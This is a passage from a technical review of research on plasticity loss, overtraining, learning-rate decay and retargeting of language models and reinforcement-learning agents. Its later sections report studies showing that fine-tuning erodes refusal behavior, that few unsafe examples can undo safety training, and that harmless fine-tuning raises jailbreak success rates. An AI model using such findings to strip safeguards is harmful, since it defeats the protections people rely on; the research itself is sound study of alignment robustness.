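None of the usual indicators of plasticity loss reliably tracked the decline. Average weight size usually grew during training, which can lower the effective learning rate. But in the 53-million-parameter model, the weights grew during the first seven cycles, while the model was still getting better at learning Vietnamese. In the 106-million-parameter model, they shrank steadily between the eighth and twentieth cycles, while its plasticity was falling.

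Dormant units accumulated in single layers. More than 95% of the units in the eighth layer of the 53-million model were dormant, as were nearly 80% in the tenth layer of the 106-million model. The 12-million model lost the most plasticity of the three models examined most closely, but its share of dormant units did not rise after the fifth cycle.

The researchers also looked at attention, which earlier work on plasticity had mostly ignored. An attention head gives each available position in the text a weight $p_i$, and the weights add up to 1. Their entropy,

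$$-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

is high if the head spreads its attention evenly and low if it concentrates on a few positions. The highest possible average in this test was 6.92. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues called a head "lazy" if its average entropy was above 90% of that maximum, and "collapsed" if it was below 10%. The lower limit is about 0.69, the entropy of a head that divides its attention equally between two positions.

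Whole layers drifted into a collapsed or lazy state. The first layer of the 12-million model increasingly collapsed, and the ninth layer of the 53-million model collapsed for several cycles and then recovered. But the share of collapsed heads rose in the 53-million model and fell in the 106-million one. Lazy heads became more common before the decline in the 106-million model and after it in the 12-million model, so they can't be a general cause of the decline.

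No single measure worked everywhere in the experiments on smaller networks either. The study measured these quantities without changing them, so it cannot show which ones matter.

### Stronger weight decay

In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether changing the weight decay in pretraining helps a model learn better afterwards. After each gradient step, the optimizer AdamW multiplies the weights by $1 - \gamma\lambda$, where $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the strength of the decay. The usual value of $\lambda$ is 0.1, which Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also used. With this value and a learning rate of 0.0004, a weight that receives no gradient would take about 17,000 updates to halve, compared with about 1,700 for a $\lambda$ of 1.0.

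Han and colleagues compared models that differed only in this setting. The models had up to 4 billion parameters and used two common designs, Llama-2 and OLMo-2. Most trained on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation. One group trained on 140, because developers often train small models for longer to make them more capable without making them more expensive to run. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on six sets of reasoning problems, including mathematics and medicine. The best of the weight decay values they tried were as follows:

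| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best for the base model's loss | Best after fine-tuning on reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In four of the five groups, the best fine-tuned model used a higher weight decay than the best base model. In the last row, the base model's loss was 2.6088 with the default weight decay of 0.1, rising slightly to 2.6208 at 0.3 and more sharply to 2.7064 at 1.0. Yet both models with higher weight decay did noticeably better than the default after fine-tuning, so choosing among the three by pretraining loss would have selected the one that fine-tuned worst.

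In the other groups, stronger decay often improved the base model too, so part of the gain after fine-tuning may have come from a better starting point. But stronger decay in pretraining consistently led to better results when Han and colleagues fine-tuned four of the OLMo-2 models on each of two datasets, using 27 combinations of learning rate, batch size and fine-tuning weight decay. It also helped when they fine-tuned models on general instructions mixed with 300 to 2,000 examples of safe behavior, which is closer to giving a model a new objective.

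The best weight decay fell from 1.0 to 0.3 as training went from 20 to 140 tokens per parameter. This may be partly because a longer run gives the same weight decay more updates to act over. Han and colleagues expect that the best value could fall further with longer training. They also warn that in very large or heavily trained models, the lower pretraining loss from weaker decay may matter more than the plasticity gained from stronger decay. Only four models were trained on 140 tokens per parameter and three had 4 billion parameters, so the best values for those groups are rough estimates.

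Why stronger decay helps is less clear. In models trained with more decay, a simple linear classifier could more easily read the topic or sentiment of a text from the internal representations, so the models may have had less to learn during fine-tuning. These models also fitted their training data less tightly. A weight decay of 1.0 also roughly halved the rank of the matrices that determine where attention goes. Low rank was usually a bad sign in the studies of smaller networks, but there it measured the variety of a network's representations, whereas here it describes the weights. Han and colleagues present all three as possible explanations because they did not vary any of them separately.

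The experiment shows that a pretraining setting affects how well a model learns later. Because it compares finished models with one another and not with their own earlier checkpoints, it does not show whether plasticity fell during pretraining.

### Models above one billion parameters

*Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) trained OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on new facts, starting from checkpoints at different stages of each model's pretraining. The latest checkpoints learned fewer of the new facts than earlier ones and forgot more of what they already knew. The earliest checkpoints learned new facts best but were weaker language models overall, so the paper recommends starting from the middle of pretraining. The pattern held across several learning rates, batch sizes and training texts.

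Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, trained six finished models further on web pages collected after their original data ended, then tested them with true-or-false and multiple-choice questions about later news. The last column gives the change in the score, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Model | Original training tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter | Change in score on later news |
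| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo2-7B | 4.05 | 555 | +0.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 1,870 | +0.02 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 2 | 2,000 | +0.07 |
| OLMo2-1B | 4.05 | 2,740 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9 | 2,800 | +0.04 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 | 7,260 | −0.01 |

Except for Llama-3.1-8B, models already trained on more tokens per parameter gained less. Llama-3.2-1B, the only model that got worse, had been trained on about four times the number of tokens at which the multilingual law predicts the onset for a model of its size.

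This is weak evidence, as Öncel and colleagues acknowledge. With six models, the correlation is not statistically significant ($p \approx 0.16$), and repeated runs varied by up to 0.015. The models also differ in design and original data. Within a model family, the model with more tokens per parameter is also the smaller one, so size could explain the difference. Llama-3.1-8B started with the highest score on later news, so it had less room to improve.

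Öncel and colleagues also updated Llama-3.2-3B three times in a row, each time on six months of web pages. On questions about the first half of 2025, the final model scored 0.589, compared with 0.591 for a model given all the data at once, so three updates caused no measurable loss of plasticity. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, where the damage usually took many more tasks to appear.

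### Worse than a fresh model?

These studies show that some language models learn less well than their earlier checkpoints or than models with less pretraining, but not that any model had become worse than a fresh one. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues trained fresh models on Vietnamese alone to put their curves on a common scale, but they do not report that any checkpoint learned less well than these fresh models.

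Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, pretrained a small language model with 100 million parameters on Wikipedia articles and then added a broader collection of web text. The longer the first stage lasted beyond its best checkpoint, the worse the model did in the second. Yet a complete reset never beat continuing from the trained model, because the loss of knowledge outweighed the gain in plasticity. Replacing each weight matrix with a nearby one that stretches its inputs about equally in every direction worked better than either, and the model then did well even after the longest first stage.

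A model trained from scratch can outperform a pretrained one when there is enough new data. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) reported this for small models, and *ATLAS* (2025) found it in models with 2 billion parameters. *ATLAS* trained a multilingual checkpoint further on a single language and compared it with a fresh model trained only on that language. The checkpoint performed better at first in all eight languages tested, but the fresh model overtook it after 144 billion to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

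This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that a language model above one billion parameters can be a worse starting point than random weights. *ATLAS* does not explain the crossover, so it may not be due to loss of plasticity. The result also depends on how much training the new task gets. The retargeting cost is below 1 for a target loss that the checkpoint reaches before the crossover, and rises above 1 only for a lower target loss. Fine-tuning normally uses far fewer than 144 billion tokens, so the pretrained model would usually still need less training than a randomly initialized one.

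## Longer pretraining and worse results after fine-tuning

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues studied OLMo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters and public checkpoints. More pretraining kept improving the base model, but the checkpoints with the most pretraining did not perform best after fine-tuning. The researchers call such a decline catastrophic overtraining, whether it follows fine-tuning or any other later change to the weights.

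### OLMo-1B after 2.3 and 3 trillion tokens

Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the checkpoints on about 180,000 instructions and preferred responses from Anthropic-HH, a dataset for training AI assistants. For each checkpoint, they chose the learning rate that gave the best score on AlpacaEval, a test in which a language model judges responses to instructions. The checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. It also did about 2% worse on ARC, a set of science questions. Overall, it was no better than a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

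AlpacaEval normally compares a model's responses with GPT-4's, but OLMo-1B would have lost nearly every comparison. The researchers therefore compared its responses with those of another fine-tuned OLMo-1B, so the scores rank the checkpoints but don't measure absolute quality.

Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but they may still decline with longer pretraining. OLMo-1B's decline began at about 2.5 trillion tokens, or 2,500 per parameter, while 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per parameter for a 7-billion-parameter model. If the threshold grows in proportion to model size, the larger model would reach it at about 17.5 trillion tokens.

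The OLMo-1B checkpoints also came from a single run in which the learning rate fell over time. Later checkpoints had therefore seen more tokens and finished at a lower learning rate, and either difference could explain their worse results after fine-tuning.

### Equal changes do more damage

To separate the two, Springer and colleagues pretrained models with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. The learning rate fell to zero by the end of every run. The researchers then altered the weights and measured the effect on perplexity for held-out web text. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better.

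They first added random noise, scaled to the size of each layer's initial weights so that it was equally strong at every token budget. The same noise raised perplexity more in models with longer pretraining, which the researchers call progressive sensitivity. Together with the steady improvement of the base model, it produces a U-shaped curve, as in this invented example:

| Pretraining | Base perplexity | Increase from noise | Perplexity with noise |
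| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 40 | 2 | 42 |
| Medium | 34 | 4 | 38 |
| Long | 32 | 9 | 41 |

Stronger noise moved the turning point to a smaller number of tokens.

Fine-tuning had a similar effect. At a given learning rate, it moved the weights about the same distance however long pretraining had lasted, but it raised web-text perplexity more in the longer-trained models. At high enough learning rates, web-text perplexity after fine-tuning again followed a U-shaped curve as pretraining lengthened, and perplexity on the new task sometimes did too.

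*The Butterfly Effect* (2025) offers separate evidence that heavily pretrained language models can be fragile. Longer pretraining could make the outcome of fine-tuning more sensitive to small disturbances along the way, both in OLMo on math problems and in MultiBERT, an older kind of language model. In small image classifiers, longer pretraining made the outcome less sensitive.

### A linear model of the turning point

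Springer and colleagues also analyzed a network simple enough to solve exactly, with two weight matrices, $W_1$ and $W_2$, and no activation functions. Its pretraining task is to reproduce a linear map $y = Ax$ with $d$ inputs and $d$ outputs. The map consists of $d$ independent features with strengths $\sigma_1 > \sigma_2 > \dots > \sigma_d$. Starting from small weights, the network learns these features one at a time, strongest first.

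Learning feature $n$ lowers the pretraining loss by $\sigma_n^2$, but it also gives noise something more to disturb. If every weight receives random noise with variance $\gamma^2$, then in the simplest case learning feature $n$ changes the expected loss by

$$\sigma_n\,(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n).$$

Learning a feature lowers the noisy network's loss if the feature's strength is above $2d\gamma^2$ and raises it if the strength is below that. With $d = 50$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the threshold is 1, so learning a feature of strength 3 lowers the loss by 6, while learning one of strength 0.5 raises it by 0.25. The network learns the weak features last, so beyond some point further pretraining only raises the noisy network's loss.

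For fine-tuning, the analysis assumes that the new task has the same features with different strengths $\tau_n$. Features learned in pretraining move to their new strengths, and unlearned ones stay at zero. After fine-tuning, having learned feature $n$ changes the pretraining loss by about

$$(\tau_n - \sigma_n)^2 - \sigma_n^2,$$

which is positive if $\tau_n$ is more than twice $\sigma_n$. If the later features are all much stronger in the new task than in the old one, longer pretraining must eventually do harm. A penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights delays the turning point, but the network then fits the new task less well.

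In this model, the harm is only to the old task. A feature that the network did not learn in pretraining stays at zero in fine-tuning and leaves an error of $\tau_n^2$. Without a penalty, longer pretraining therefore improves the final fit to the new task.

### Learning less or losing more

A fine-tuned model may perform poorly because it lost plasticity and learned the new task badly, or because it learned the task but forgot more of its earlier abilities. Springer and colleagues found both problems, even after tuning the learning rate for the new task. The table shows what eventually happened as pretraining got longer.

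| Model | New task | Performance on the new task | Earlier abilities after fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-1B | Following instructions | Worse | Worse |
| OLMo-1B | Answering questions about images | Kept improving | Worse on some tests |
| 30 million parameters | Math, code and sentiment (three tasks) | No decline | Worse |
| 30 million parameters | Judging whether one text implies another | Worse | Worse |
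| 30 million parameters | Classifying questions | Worse | No decline |
| 30 million parameters | Questions about social situations | No decline | No decline |

Damage to earlier abilities was more common than worse learning, and in the image task it was the only problem. The instruction-following result is harder to classify because a good response also depends on general knowledge and fluency. A model that has lost some of these may score lower on AlpacaEval even if it has learned to follow instructions.

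The clearest evidence of worse learning comes from experiments that measure only the new task, such as the probes that tested multilingual models on Vietnamese. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained language models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters on code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of pretraining and mostly on English for the second. These models ended with a higher loss on English than models that had started with English. But the models that started with English also saw far more of it, which could explain part of the gap. Harwani and Zheng report that training largely converged in each half, which reduces this concern but doesn't eliminate it.

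### Learning-rate decay and sharpness

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, focused on the loss of earlier abilities. They fine-tuned four models with a billion parameters on Anthropic-HH at several learning rates, then compared them at the same fine-tuning loss. Models trained at higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability, and the difference did not come from how well they had fitted the new data.

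Their internal representations had also moved further from the base model's. When Rofin and colleagues varied the size of individual updates, the change in representations grew roughly in proportion to update size, but the reduction in loss grew more slowly. Larger updates therefore change the representations more for the same progress on the new task. Starting from a sharper checkpoint had the same effect as raising the learning rate.

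This links forgetting to how developers end pretraining. Gradient descent tends to sharpen the loss surface until the largest curvature reaches about $2/\eta$, the limit for stable training at learning rate $\eta$. Most developers lower the learning rate toward the end because this improves the base model, but it also raises the limit. If $\eta$ falls to a tenth of its value, the surface can become ten times as sharp.

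Rofin and colleagues could check the timing in two models, SmolLM3 and Apertus, because their developers kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and then lowered it. In both, sharpness stayed flat at first and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning increased at the same point. Rofin and colleagues conclude that learning-rate decay, rather than the number of tokens alone, drives overtraining, though they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. They also estimated sharpness by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed, which is close to the noise test for progressive sensitivity. Their result is therefore better evidence of when the sensitivity arises than of what it consists of.

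Learning rate decay is probably only part of the explanation. Springer and colleagues decayed the learning rate to zero in all their small models, yet the models pretrained for longer were more sensitive. A longer run does make more updates at low learning rates, which gives sharpness more time to grow, but even in that case the length of training matters.

A more direct test is to leave out learning rate decay. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, using models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and tuning the fine-tuning learning rate separately for each model. Without decay, pretraining loss was 0.071 higher in the smaller model and 0.127 higher in the larger one than the best result from any schedule with decay, but average scores after fine-tuning were 0.3 and 1.1 points higher. The advantage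 was 0.7 points for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens. Models with decay ended up two to three times as sharp as those without it, by a measure of average curvature. The average score combines instruction following with knowledge and truthfulness, so the gains, which are small, could reflect better learning, less forgetting or both.

Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as "shifted towards plasticity," meaning they are more likely to learn new features and forget old ones, which is the reverse of lost plasticity. Their experiments show that the features of such models change more easily, but not that the models need fewer updates to learn a task or perform it better. The researchers did not study performance on unseen fine-tuning data. The sharper checkpoints were also more likely to overshoot the point of lowest loss in a single update.

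### Gentler fine-tuning

If large steps cause the damage, smaller ones should reduce it. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. A lower learning rate with smaller batches lowered the score on the new task by 1.03 percentage points but preserved 9.27 points more on tests of earlier abilities. A 14-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

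The trade-off was much worse on questions from the US bar exam. The setting with the best results raised accuracy by 23.3 points but lowered earlier abilities by 9.9 points. When Joshi and colleagues allowed a loss of at most 3 points, the gain shrank to 7.3 points.

A lower learning rate can also lead to worse results. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that trained briefly on reasoning problems. Its score on an instruction-following test fell from 64.2% to 54.3% at the higher of two learning rates, and to 40.5% at a rate one fifth as large. A second pass through the data at the lower rate raised the score only to 41.6%.

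Another option is to change the objective gradually. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, repeated the OLMo-1B experiment with the loss

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{pretraining}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{fine-tuning}},$$

where $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 early in fine-tuning. With an abrupt switch, results again got worse with longer pretraining. With the gradual switch, they held steady or improved, and the best result on Tulu, another set of instructions, came from the last checkpoint. Mixing some pretraining text into the whole of fine-tuning also helped. The last checkpoint could therefore still learn well, and part of the apparent overtraining came from the way the new objective was introduced. Both methods need access to the pretraining data or something similar, which a developer who adapts someone else's model may not have.

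### Pretraining that penalizes sharpness

The developer of the base model can also prepare it for later changes. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) start from an approximation. If fine-tuning moves the weights by $\Delta$, the pretraining loss rises by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\,\kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of the move. Halving the distance cuts the damage to a quarter if the direction stays the same, while halving the curvature cuts it in half without restricting how far the weights can move.

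To reduce curvature, they used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). Before each update, SAM moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favors regions where the loss stays low nearby, but it roughly doubles the compute needed for training because each update requires two gradient computations.

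In 60-million-parameter models pretrained on 192 billion tokens, SAM reduced forgetting by 80% after fine-tuning on code. At the same fine-tuning loss, the pretraining loss rose by 0.1 instead of 0.5. The advantage grew with the number of pretraining tokens. It also remained when Watts and colleagues compared base models with equal pretraining loss, so it did not come only from SAM slowing training down.

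A higher peak learning rate and a shorter decay period also helped, and these changes took less compute. Decay over the last 20% of training gave the best base model, but 5%, the shortest period tested, gave the best balance between learning and forgetting.

Using SAM only during the decay period kept much of the benefit and added about 10% to the computation. Watts and colleagues tested this by training OLMo-2-1B, which had already trained on 4 trillion tokens, on another 50 billion with SAM. The resulting model scored 42.9 on a set of general tests, against 43.2 with the standard method. At matched fine-tuning loss, it forgot 31% less than the standard model after training on one set of math problems, 22% less after another and 35% less after general instructions. 4-bit quantization, which compresses the weights by storing them less precisely, degraded it 40% less. Forgetting did not improve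 after fine-tuning on a music dataset, for unknown reasons.

Curvature at the starting point is only a rough guide to the damage from fine-tuning. Watts and colleagues found that the curvature-based approximation usually overestimated the loss after fine-tuning, but in an example from Springer and colleagues, the actual loss was substantially higher than predicted. The distance the weights move is no better a guide on its own. Joshi and colleagues saw no noticeable difference in this distance between settings that caused severe forgetting and those that did not.

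### Collateral damage as a cost of retargeting

Under the same training procedure, OLMo-1B's later checkpoints learned the image task at least as well as earlier ones but lost more of their other abilities. The retargeting cost does not include that loss, so the later checkpoints would not look harder to retarget by that measure.

If the developer limits how much the model may forget, the damage can lead to slower learning, because a sensitive model then needs smaller steps and therefore more updates. It may also never reach the target score. The bar exam results show how much such a limit can matter, but they come from a single pretrained model, so they cannot show whether longer pretraining worsens the trade-off.

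The abilities at risk include safety behavior. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, most of the losses were on tasks where the model wrote a response, including tests of whether it refused harmful requests and resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards. Scores on multiple-choice tests were more stable, so a developer who checked only those could miss much of the damage. A model that forgets easily might be easier to retarget when the goal is to remove an old behavior, but these experiments did not test that, because they treated all forgetting of earlier abilities as a loss.

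## Training a language model toward a new objective

The experiments described so far provide only indirect evidence on whether more optimization toward one objective makes a system harder to retarget, because most of them gave a trained network new data or a new task but the same kind of goal. For example, a classifier that switches from cats and houses to stop signs and school buses still has to label images correctly, and a multilingual model that starts training on Vietnamese still has to predict the next token.

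### A new task, a changed world or a changed reward

Abbas and colleagues tested an Atari agent whose task changed with each new game. Slow learning after such a change could come from the unfamiliar images as easily as from the new goal.

In a changed world, actions have new effects but the reward stays the same. In *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch (2024) trained agents to get through a door that only a yellow key would open, then changed the door so that only a blue key worked. The ant on a floor with changing friction and the robot arm with the locked joint are other examples.

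In the strict sense, retargeting changes only the agent's reward and leaves its environment the same. For a language model, this means the prompts stay the same but responses are judged by a different standard.

A network can start to learn more slowly even without any of these changes. Nikishin and colleagues saved an agent's policy every 10 million frames as it learned the Atari game Up N Down. They then trained a network to predict the future rewards under each saved policy in turn, and the network took longer and longer to fit them. A test of retargeting therefore needs a comparison that separates the effect of the new reward from a general slowdown in learning.

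### Experiments that change only the reward

In *Reward Inflation* (2026), SAC agents controlling a simulated cheetah trained for a million steps to run forward and then trained to run backward. Agents trained with reward inflation, which reduces the number of dormant units, recovered faster after the switch and had a higher average reward (p = 0.044, eight runs per group) than agents trained without it, though the two groups performed similarly later on. The experiment does not show that having fewer dormant units caused the faster recovery.

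In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022), Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested agents that learn to predict the effects of their actions and plan with those predictions. The environment had two exits, with rewards of 4 and 2. After the agents had learned to head for the better exit from almost everywhere, its reward fell to 1. The agents could experience this change only from a small area around that exit, which they could not leave without ending the episode. An agent with a good model of the world could still infer that it should head for the other exit from anywhere outside that area.

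PlaNet and DreamerV2, two well-known agents of this type, adapted poorly, as MuZero had in an earlier study. Such a failure can occur without loss of plasticity, because Wan and colleagues also found it in agents that had no neural network and stored their predictions in tables, updated at a fixed rate. Three versions of these agents learned the original task about equally well, but only one adapted to the new reward.

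One of the two agents that failed updated its value estimate only for the state it was in, so the lower reward did not change its estimates for other states. The other predicted two steps ahead, but its predictions were based on how it had behaved under the old reward. Once the agents could start from anywhere, all of them learned the new task. The two-step agent could still learn, but what it had learned about the world was specific to its old goal.

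In *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features*, Chua, Precup and Richards (2026) gave an agent +1 for reaching a green box and −1 for reaching a yellow one, then swapped the rewards. The floor also became more or less slippery over time, so both the reward and the environment changed. In this environment and in simulated robots whose mass drifted, methods that protect existing knowledge did better than methods that restore plasticity, such as resets. Chua and colleagues conclude that unstable learning did more harm than a lack of plasticity when change was gradual.

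These studies compare agents and training methods but don't vary the amount of training before the reward changes, so they don't show whether longer training on the old reward makes the new one harder to learn.

### From imitation to reward

Developers often change a language model's objective partway through training, first fine-tuning it to imitate good responses and then using reinforcement learning to reward good results. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether too much imitation makes the reinforcement learning less effective.

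In one experiment, EvoLM-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, was fine-tuned on 100,000 math examples. To compare a checkpoint from after 2 passes through the examples with one from after 32, both were trained further with the same reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight answers to each problem and received a reward of 1 for each correct answer and −1 for each wrong one.

Before reinforcement learning, the longer-trained checkpoint correctly answered 15.8% of a standard set of math problems, slightly more than the 15.2% after 2 passes. But its next-token probabilities were far more concentrated, with an average entropy of 0.024, compared with 0.184 after 2 passes. If only two tokens were possible, the longer-trained checkpoint would pick the less likely one about once in 280 times, instead of once in 22.

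The scores below give equal weight to five math tests and three tests of general science and knowledge.

| Starting point | Before reinforcement learning | After | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 passes | 9.1 | 17.0 | 7.9 |
| 32 passes | 10.0 | 14.9 | 4.9 |
| 32 passes, with a loss that counts unlikely tokens less | 8.5 | 15.2 | 6.7 |
| 32 passes, then repaired | 5.4 | 17.5 | 12.1 |

The 32-pass checkpoint started 0.9 points ahead of the 2-pass checkpoint but finished 2.1 points behind it, so having less room to improve does not fully explain its smaller gain.

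During reinforcement learning, the 32-pass checkpoint had much larger gradients, yet its weights moved less. This can happen because the size of AdamW's updates depends little on the overall size of the gradients, which Liu and colleagues also capped. If gradients from successive batches point in conflicting directions, they partly cancel in the optimizer's running average, which makes the updates smaller. Liu and colleagues attribute the training difficulty to overconfident predictions and a sharper loss surface.

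A lack of exploration may also contribute to the difficulty. The algorithm compares the eight answers to each problem with one another, so if they are all the same, it has nothing to reinforce. Teaching the new objective with examples instead of rewards might therefore remove part of the difficulty.

To repair the model, Liu and colleagues first averaged its weights with those of the base model:

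$$\theta_{\text{fused}} = 0.5\,\theta_{\text{32 passes}} + 0.5\,\theta_{\text{base}}.$$

They then found the positions in sample responses where the model's certainty had changed most during fine-tuning. Many of these were logical connectives rather than facts or calculations. For each position, they estimated how much each unit raised the correct token's score, and restored the top 1% of units to their base-model weights.

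Averaging alone raised the final score from 14.9 to 17.0, and restoring the units brought it to 17.5. The gain of 12.1 points looks large mainly because the repair had lowered the starting score to 5.4. The repaired model's advantage came from the general tests, since on the math tests it finished at 19.7, slightly below the 2-pass checkpoint's 20.0.

The repair also raised the 2-pass checkpoint's final score on the general tests from 14.1 to 16.3, but lowered its math score from 20.0 to 18.9. So some of the benefit seems to come from moving back toward the base model, even when a checkpoint has had only moderate fine-tuning.

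The results were less consistent in Qwen3-8B, which learned to use tools in simulated customer service. After reinforcement learning on retail tasks, the moderately fine-tuned model succeeded in 78.3% of them, the heavily fine-tuned one in 70.3% and the repaired one in 77.0%. On airline tasks, which were not part of the training, the heavily fine-tuned model did best at 19.9%, compared with 16.1% for the moderately fine-tuned model and 17.5% for the repaired one.

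In the math experiment, the model went from imitating solutions to finding correct answers in the same subject. These objectives largely agree, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would respond to a goal that conflicts with its earlier training. Thirty-two passes is also an extreme amount of fine-tuning, and Liu and colleagues left out weight decay and learning-rate decay so that the damage would show fully. They compared scores after the same reinforcement learning procedure, so their results don't show how many updates a model needs to reach a set score on a new objective.

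### Fewer solvable problems after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can reduce the variety of answers that later reinforcement learning depends on. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, trained language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on about 40,000 math problems. They measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. For a problem the model solves with probability $p$ on each attempt, this is $1-(1-p)^k$.

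Success on a single attempt rose steadily during training, but success within 256 attempts fell below the base model's after about 300 steps and kept falling. An invented example with two problems illustrates how both can happen:

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 50% | 2% | 26% | 99.7% |
| After training | 95% | 0.1% | 47.6% | 61.3% |

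Nguyen and colleagues trace the narrowing to interference between problems. If the model trains on solution $y$ to problem $x$, the log-probability of solution $y'$ to another problem $x'$ changes by about

$$\eta\,A(x,y)\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y' \mid x'),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A$ is positive if $y$ is better than expected. The dot product measures how much the two solutions affect each other, much like an entry in the neural tangent kernel. Over the course of training, updates on some problems had more and more influence on others, and correct solutions from the base model became less likely. Problems that the model already solved often supplied most of the useful reward. If it never produced a correct solution to a problem, there was nothing to reinforce.

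The narrowing is avoidable. Nguyen and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model only on problems it rarely solved, with a penalty that helped preserve its earlier behavior, and its success over many attempts rose throughout training.

If a new objective favored solutions that a model had almost stopped producing, reinforcement learning would rarely sample them. The model might still learn them quickly from examples. Nguyen and colleagues did not change the objective, so they tested neither possibility.

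### Returning to pretrained behavior

A model can also learn a new objective and then lose it during further fine-tuning. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this tendency to return to pretraining behavior elasticity. The paper divides it into resistance, a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behavior, and rebound, a fine-tuned model's quick return to that behavior.

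One study tested resistance by saving three checkpoints during a single pass of fine-tuning, then training earlier checkpoints to imitate later ones and later checkpoints to imitate earlier ones. Across three models and three datasets, the training loss was always lower when a later checkpoint imitated an earlier one. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The losses were also measured on different texts, so part of the difference could reflect how predictable each checkpoint's responses were.

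The rebound test is closer to retargeting. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe responses and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower when the models were then trained on the opposite kind. The decline then leveled off, which Ji and colleagues interpret as the models approaching their pretrained behavior.

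Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the initial fall was faster in larger models. It was also faster after more pretraining, in TinyLlama checkpoints trained on 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens. Overtraining could also explain the TinyLlama result, since longer pretraining can make a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. A comparison with fine-tuning on a neutral task would help separate the two explanations.

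Ji and colleagues explain elasticity with an analogy to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches a stiff spring less than a soft one. In their theory, a dataset's size acts as its stiffness:

$$|D_{\text{pretraining}}|\;\Delta_{\text{pretraining}} \approx |D_{\text{alignment}}|\;\Delta_{\text{alignment}},$$

where $\Delta$ is how far further training moves the model away from each dataset. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large, the model moves about 10,000 times as far from the alignment data. The theory treats the model as if it learned from all the data together, while real fine-tuning comes after pretraining and uses separate data. It also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data.

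Elasticity is a different kind of resistance from loss of plasticity. A network that has lost plasticity learns slowly, while a model that rebounds quickly relearns its earlier behavior. Elasticity can therefore make retargeting harder or easier, depending on the new objective. Teaching a safe model to be unsafe may take very few examples, while making safe behavior last may take many. Model size also seems to affect the two in opposite ways, since larger models kept their plasticity longer in the multilingual experiments but rebounded more in the elasticity experiments.

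A model can return to pretrained behavior even if the new data do not oppose the old objective. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes training models on 3,000 harmless instructions, chosen in different ways from a set of 15,000. Before this training, attacks designed to elicit harmful responses from Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 2.1% of the time. The success rate rose to 18.4% after training on the examples with the largest gradients, 12.7% after training on a random selection and 5.8% after training on examples with moderate gradients.

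Training on the large-gradient examples also left the model's predictions closer to the pretrained model's. Many of these examples called for short answers where the aligned model would have written at length. The gradients pointed only weakly toward the pretrained weights, and only in parts of the last layer, so elasticity may not fully explain the result.

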